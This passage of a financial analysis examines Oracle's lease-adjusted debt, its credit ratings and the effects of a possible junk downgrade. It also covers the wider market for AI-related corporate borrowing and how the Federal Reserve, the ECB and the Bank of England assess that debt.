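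The dispute centers on how to treat leases. PPC Land reports that S&P added the $260 billion of leases that had not started by May 2026 to Oracle's debt. S&P can't have added the full amount immediately, because Oracle's debt would then have been about 13 times its yearly earnings, and Chang's figure for May was 3.6 times. S&P probably counts each lease at its discounted value from the year it starts. It also normally subtracts spare cash from debt, which lowers the ratio further.

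S&P's approach is reasonable if the new buildings earn money soon after they open. A rough calculation shows how much Oracle would have to earn:

| Oracle's debt once all the leases in its May 2026 accounts have started | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Borrowings, minus the cash Oracle may have in May 2027 | 119 |
| Leases that had started by May 2026 | 38 |
| Leases that had not started, discounted | 164 |
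| Total | 321 |

To keep that total at 4.5 times earnings, Oracle would need to earn about $71 billion a year before rent, interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. In the summer of 2026 it was earning about $40 billion a year, after paying some rent. If revenue reached the $180 billion that Fitch expects in 2029, Oracle would need earnings before those costs of about 39% of revenue, well below its current percentage. That is achievable even though renting out computing is less profitable than selling software. If revenue reached only $120 billion, Oracle would need 59%, which would be hard with so much of its revenue from computing.

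The critics and the agencies therefore disagree mostly about whether Oracle will receive the revenue. Fitch said in February that it might take negative action if debt stayed above 3.5 times earnings, or above 4 times with rent included. According to Ranganathan, Oracle's reported figures put its borrowings at about 4.3 times earnings in May. Fitch may calculate the ratio differently, but it kept the rating largely because it expects Oracle's finances to improve.

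In July, S&P expected Oracle to raise more capital over the following two to three years, and to sell more stock if its credit deteriorated. Oracle weakened that assumption in October by promising not to sell more stock until mid-2030. If earnings disappoint, Oracle may have to choose between breaking that promise and losing its investment-grade rating.

The rating agencies have a good case that Oracle can pay its debts for the next two or three years, since it has plenty of cash and little debt falling due. Their case is weaker from 2029, when Oracle will need OpenAI to pay in full and developers will have to refinance their construction loans. S&P's BBB- rating with a stable outlook seems a little generous for that period, and Moody's negative outlook seems to describe the risk better.

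### What a fall to junk would do

One more cut by S&P would take its rating of Oracle to junk. Bloomberg's main index of American investment-grade corporate bonds uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings, so Oracle would stay in it until Moody's or Fitch also lowered its rating to junk, two steps below either agency's current rating. But some funds and insurers follow stricter rules and might have to sell its bonds after S&P's cut alone.

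Lindsay Tyler of Morgan Stanley described a downgrade to junk as a medium-term risk rather than an immediate one. Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in the Bloomberg index in July, more than any non-financial company except Amazon, according to *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026). By comparison, Ford's downgrade in 2020 brought about $36 billion of bonds into the junk market. Oracle's bonds would make up roughly 8% of that market, and many junk-bond funds limit how much they hold of one company, so prices might have to fall a long way to attract enough buyers. The bonds already trade at junk yields, which should limit the drop, but investors who have to sell couldn't wait for a better price.

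Most of Oracle's existing bonds pay fixed interest, so its interest costs would rise slowly. Paying one extra percentage point to refinance the roughly $17 billion due by May 2028 would add about $170 million a year. Short-term borrowing could be a more immediate problem. S&P's July cut also lowered Oracle's rating for commercial paper, which companies sell to borrow for a few weeks or months, to A-3, a grade that few investors buy. Oracle's funding plan also relies partly on suppliers that let it pay later for chips, and they might want their money sooner.

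Some contracts depend directly on Oracle's credit rating. Ranganathan reports that the interest on Oracle's $10 billion credit line and the funding of the $14 billion Michigan bond are linked to it. Ranganathan doesn't explain the Michigan link further, but each extra quarter of a percentage point of interest on that bond would cost $35 million a year. Oracle has also warned that a downgrade could affect the terms of its data-center leases.

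The developers would struggle most. Vantage and Stack have to replace $56 billion of construction loans with long-term debt by about 2031, and they hope to sell much of the new debt to insurers and pension funds that want investment-grade bonds. A bond that relies on Oracle's rent would rarely get a higher rating than Oracle. Banks would probably lower their caps on exposure to Oracle at the same time, which would make it harder for the developers to extend the construction loans instead.

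In the earlier example of a project company with $10 billion of debt, Oracle's rent was $1.24 billion a year. If the long-term debt cost 9%, about what Oracle's 2036 bond yielded in December, the yearly installment would be $1.17 billion. The rent would cover that and leave $66 million a year for the investors who put up $2.5 billion, a return of less than 3%. They would have little reason to put in more money if the lenders asked for it.

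## Is the shortage of lenders specific to Oracle?

In the winter of 2025–26 the shortage was mostly specific to Oracle, because stronger technology companies were borrowing far more than Oracle at low interest rates. Since the summer of 2026, investors have started to ask those companies for higher yields too, which suggests that the market is nearing the limit of how much AI debt it can absorb. If lenders only distrust Oracle, a developer can find another tenant, but if they have too much AI debt of every kind, a more creditworthy tenant will help less and less.

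### What stronger companies pay

Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent Alphabet sold about $194 billion of bonds in 2026 up to July 7, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, according to CNA's *Hyperscaler debt binge pushes yields up as investor demand cools* (2026). Oracle accounted for $25 billion of the 2026 total, so the other three raised about $169 billion in little more than six months. That is over two and a half times the $66 billion that banks lent for Oracle's campuses in Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico.

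They also borrowed cheaply. The median bond of five to seven years paid 0.6 percentage points more than risk-free debt, up from 0.5 in 2025. The median for bonds of two to four years was 0.4 points, while Oracle's three-year notes in November paid about 2.4 points more than Treasuries. The medians include Oracle's own bonds and stop in July, so the comparison is imperfect, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by timing.

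Alphabet raised close to $60 billion from bonds in about four months, four times what it had borrowed that way in its first 26 years, according to Bloomberg's *$300 Billion AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo*. It sold the bonds in six currencies. Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds in a single offering in July, after raising more than $3 billion in Swiss francs in May. Meta's position is a little weaker because S&P put a negative outlook on its AA- rating in late October, The Daily Upside reported, though that rating is still six steps above Oracle's.

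Microsoft seems to have sold few bonds or none by July, since CNA's count of issuers does not include it. The company relies heavily on leases instead, as it did when it took over the Abilene expansion from Oracle. The Hindustan Times reported in April that Wall Street was largely giving Google, Microsoft and Meta whatever they asked for.

All this supports the first explanation, but part of Oracle's problem was the kind of debt its projects needed. The other companies mostly sold bonds, while Oracle's landlords needed construction loans from a much smaller group of banks. Oracle had no trouble selling $25 billion of its own bonds in February, when those banks were still struggling with the Vantage loans.

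### Oracle is not the weakest borrower

By late 2026, debt investors considered some other companies riskier than Oracle. On November 25, CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 traded at 75 to 81 cents on the dollar and yielded more than 17%, according to *Oracle Anleihen*. A five-year credit default swap on SoftBank cost about 501 basis points, compared with 377 for Oracle on the same day.

Oracle and CoreWeave sell computing to OpenAI, and SoftBank has invested heavily in it. Investors may be charging all three more to borrow because they worry that OpenAI won't earn enough to pay its bills. That can't be the only reason, because CoreWeave also has customers with junk credit ratings or no rating. Still, investors are wary not just of Oracle but of a group of indebted companies whose income or investments depend on a few young AI businesses.

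### How much AI debt is there?

Estimates of AI borrowing in 2026 differ because each one counts different companies and different kinds of debt.

| Source of estimate | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | debt for advanced computing, up to October | more than $680 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | AI-related debt, up to November 3 | $687 billion |
| Unnamed market estimate, late November | AI-related debt | $599 billion |
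| JPMorgan | investment-grade AI bonds, full year | $368 billion |
| Bank of England | bonds of the largest cloud companies, full year | more than $305 billion |

The Federal Reserve counts private sales to large institutions but leaves out another common type of private placement, as EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains. Goldman's figure comes from Inc. Russia (2026) and JPMorgan's from newmoney's *AI* (2026).

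Borrowing has clearly grown, though its level is less certain. Goldman put the 2025 total at $322 billion, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt*, so borrowing had more than doubled with two months of the year left. Advanced computing accounted for about 31% of investment-grade borrowing by American companies outside finance in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026).

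Morgan Stanley estimates that large technology companies can pay for only about half of $3 trillion of AI spending through 2028, leaving about $1.5 trillion for lenders and other investors. The $1.5 trillion figure now looks low. Inc. Russia reports that in September, UBS expected the largest cloud companies to invest about $940 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, which together equal about three-quarters of the $3 trillion.

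The companies' own cash has also stopped keeping up with their investment. In July, Goldman expected the five largest to generate roughly $778 billion from their operations in 2026 and to invest $750 billion. If UBS's higher investment estimate covers the same companies, they would be about $160 billion short. Alphabet has already reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public in 2004, according to Axios.

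### Signs that the market is filling up

Investors are still buying the large cloud companies' bonds, but demand has weakened. Orders fell from nearly five times the amount on offer in February to less than twice in July, according to figures from the investment firm Apollo reported by CNA. Orders for Amazon's bonds fell from 3.4 times the amount on offer in March to 1.6 times in July. Companies also had to offer a median of 0.12 percentage points more than their existing bonds paid, compared with about 0.02 in 2025.

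A Goldman trader wrote in July that $25 billion of new AI debt was now enough to strain investors, when it had once taken more than $75 billion, according to 赵 in *AI债务泡沫要破了？*. This is one trader's impression after a bad month. By a more useful measure from Goldman's strategists, investors have room for only about $510 billion more debt from the large cloud companies before they hold as much of it as they hold from America's big banks. Goldman has since forecast that the five largest cloud companies will borrow $440 billion in 2027, which would take up most of that room in a year.

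But the size of the banks' debt is only a benchmark, and investors can exceed it, though they would probably want higher yields. Alphabet's bond sales in yen, euros and Swiss francs also show that a strong company can find buyers who still have room for its debt.

Goldman's analysts expect saturation to become the main obstacle to new borrowing, because investment funds, like banks, limit how much debt they hold from one borrower and one industry. Even a company as safe as Alphabet could run short of buyers for its debt. The European Central Bank (ECB) has found that large cloud companies already pay higher interest than other borrowers with the same ratings, especially on long bonds, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. Either investors think the ratings are too generous or they already own enough of this debt. The ECB leaned towards the first explanation, but funds close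 to their limits would also demand higher interest.

Very large deals keep getting done, which is the strongest evidence against a market-wide shortage. Inc. Russia reported in November that borrowers had announced more than $67 billion of new AI financing since October 29. Apollo and Blackstone led a $35 billion deal to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, and SpaceX arranged $32 billion for chips in the second half of November. If lenders across the market had reached their limits, they would turn such deals away or demand ruinous terms.

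After a selloff in the autumn, some lenders became reluctant to add AI debt and some borrowers shelved planned bond sales, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. The article includes no company names, so readers can't tell whether strong borrowers were affected.

The two explanations are compatible. Oracle ran out of willing lenders early because its credit was weak for its size and its landlords depended on banks. Stronger companies can still borrow more, but they are quickly using up that capacity. So far they have had to pay slightly more to borrow, and Oracle's experience with the Vantage and New Mexico loans shows what can happen as a company gets closer to the limit.

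### What central banks worry about

The Federal Reserve, the ECB and the Bank of England all examined AI debt in November 2026. Their main figures measure different things, so they can't be added together.

| Central bank | What it measured | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | exposure of the largest American banks to big technology companies, data-center developers, private credit funds, utilities and others | close to $1 trillion |
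| ECB | euro-area banks' commitments to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain | €24.3 billion |
| Bank of England | debt and other commitments of the largest cloud companies | just over $4 trillion |
| Bank of England, citing Morgan Stanley | data-center spending that private credit may finance from 2026 to 2028 | about $700 billion |

The Federal Reserve's $1 trillion figure covers a very broad category. Even if the largest American banks held all $66 billion of the loans for Oracle's campuses, which they don't, those loans would make up less than 7% of it. A 20% loss on the whole $1 trillion would be $200 billion spread over several banks, and JPMorgan alone had $346 billion of capital in June. According to *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值* (樊, 2026), the Federal Reserve considers the banking system sound, with capital close to record levels.

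Euro-area banks have even less at stake. Borrowers had not yet drawn €11 billion of these banks' €24.3 billion in credit, according to UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concludes that a fall in the value of AI-related assets would do these banks little direct harm but could hurt them through their links with funds and other non-bank lenders.

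Those other lenders hold more of the riskier data-center debt. Lichtenberg lists high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (funds that lend to smaller businesses) as holders of it. The largest life insurers are also heavily leveraged by historical standards, according to 樊. An insurer has an advantage over a fund because its customers usually can't withdraw their money all at once, but it would still have to absorb the losses.

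Large technology companies stand behind some of this debt through leases and guarantees. That could protect lenders from losses, but it also means the companies could lose far more than their reported debt suggests, as the Federal Reserve pointed out, according to *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026). Such commitments at seven companies, including Oracle, could total more than $3 trillion, though that figure is undiscounted and much of it would never fall due at once.

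None of the three central banks described data-center debt as an immediate threat to banks' solvency. They worry more about a sudden fall in prices that spreads from one market to another. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November that he worried more about heavily indebted hedge funds having to sell quickly than about direct losses, since the debt behind the boom was still limited. TNOnline's *Fed* reports that he also expected a sharp correction to hurt economic growth by reducing spending on infrastructure. John Williams of the New York Fed had been even calmer in August, noting that the borrowers had high earnings, according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). That describes Alphabet well, but not the project companies that borrow to build for Oracle.

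The Bank of England set out plans to reduce capital requirements for some British lenders on the same day it published its warning, Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. It probably wouldn't have done this if it feared for those lenders, though they are mostly domestic banks that probably have little AI debt. The Bank had also recently seen companies on the Nasdaq index lose more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November, with limited effect on other markets, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. But a fall in share prices doesn't show whether a developer can refinance a construction loan.

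The Bank of England's observation about private credit matters most for the pace of building. Some funds are becoming choosier about data-center deals, and trouble at one company can make it harder to finance similar projects, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). If Morgan Stanley is right about a $1.5 trillion financing gap, these funds have to provide nearly half of it, $700 billion, by 2028. Construction would slow if they turned down more deals, even if none of the funds failed.

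### Who gets the computing capacity?

More expensive debt favors companies with good credit, because they can offer the same computing for less. The table shows what three borrowers would pay each year for $10 billion of chips if they repaid the debt in five equal installments. The rate for a strong cloud company adds CNA's median of 0.6 percentage points to a Treasury yield of about 5%. The rates for Oracle and CoreWeave are the yields on their bonds due in 2031, as of late 2026.

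| Borrower | Interest rate | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cloud company | 5.6% | $2.35 billion |
| Oracle | 8.5% | $2.54 billion |
| CoreWeave | 17% | $3.13 billion |

Oracle would pay 8% more than a strong rival, which would reduce its profit but probably wouldn't stop it from buying the chips. CoreWeave would pay 33% more. In practice it can borrow at much less than 17% by pledging its customers' contracts, but even half that 33% gap would make it hard to compete on price.

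When debt is scarce, a company that can't finance a site doesn't get it, however much it is willing to pay. The Abilene expansion is the one documented case in which a shortage of lenders apparently changed the tenant. Crusoe is still building there, so the change won't reduce the world's computing capacity, but Microsoft will control 672 megawatts that Oracle had wanted for a customer.

The evidence that financing has delayed capacity is weaker. Related Digital took six months to finance the Michigan campus after OpenAI announced it, but there is no report that this delayed the opening. The New Mexico campus is reportedly running a year late because of its gas supply and permits rather than financing.

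Developers had arranged construction financing for all five of Oracle's campuses by the end of April 2026. A further tightening of credit would therefore have little effect on the capacity already promised to OpenAI, at least until the construction loans start to fall due in late 2029. It would matter sooner for any new campus OpenAI wants, especially if Oracle has to be the tenant.
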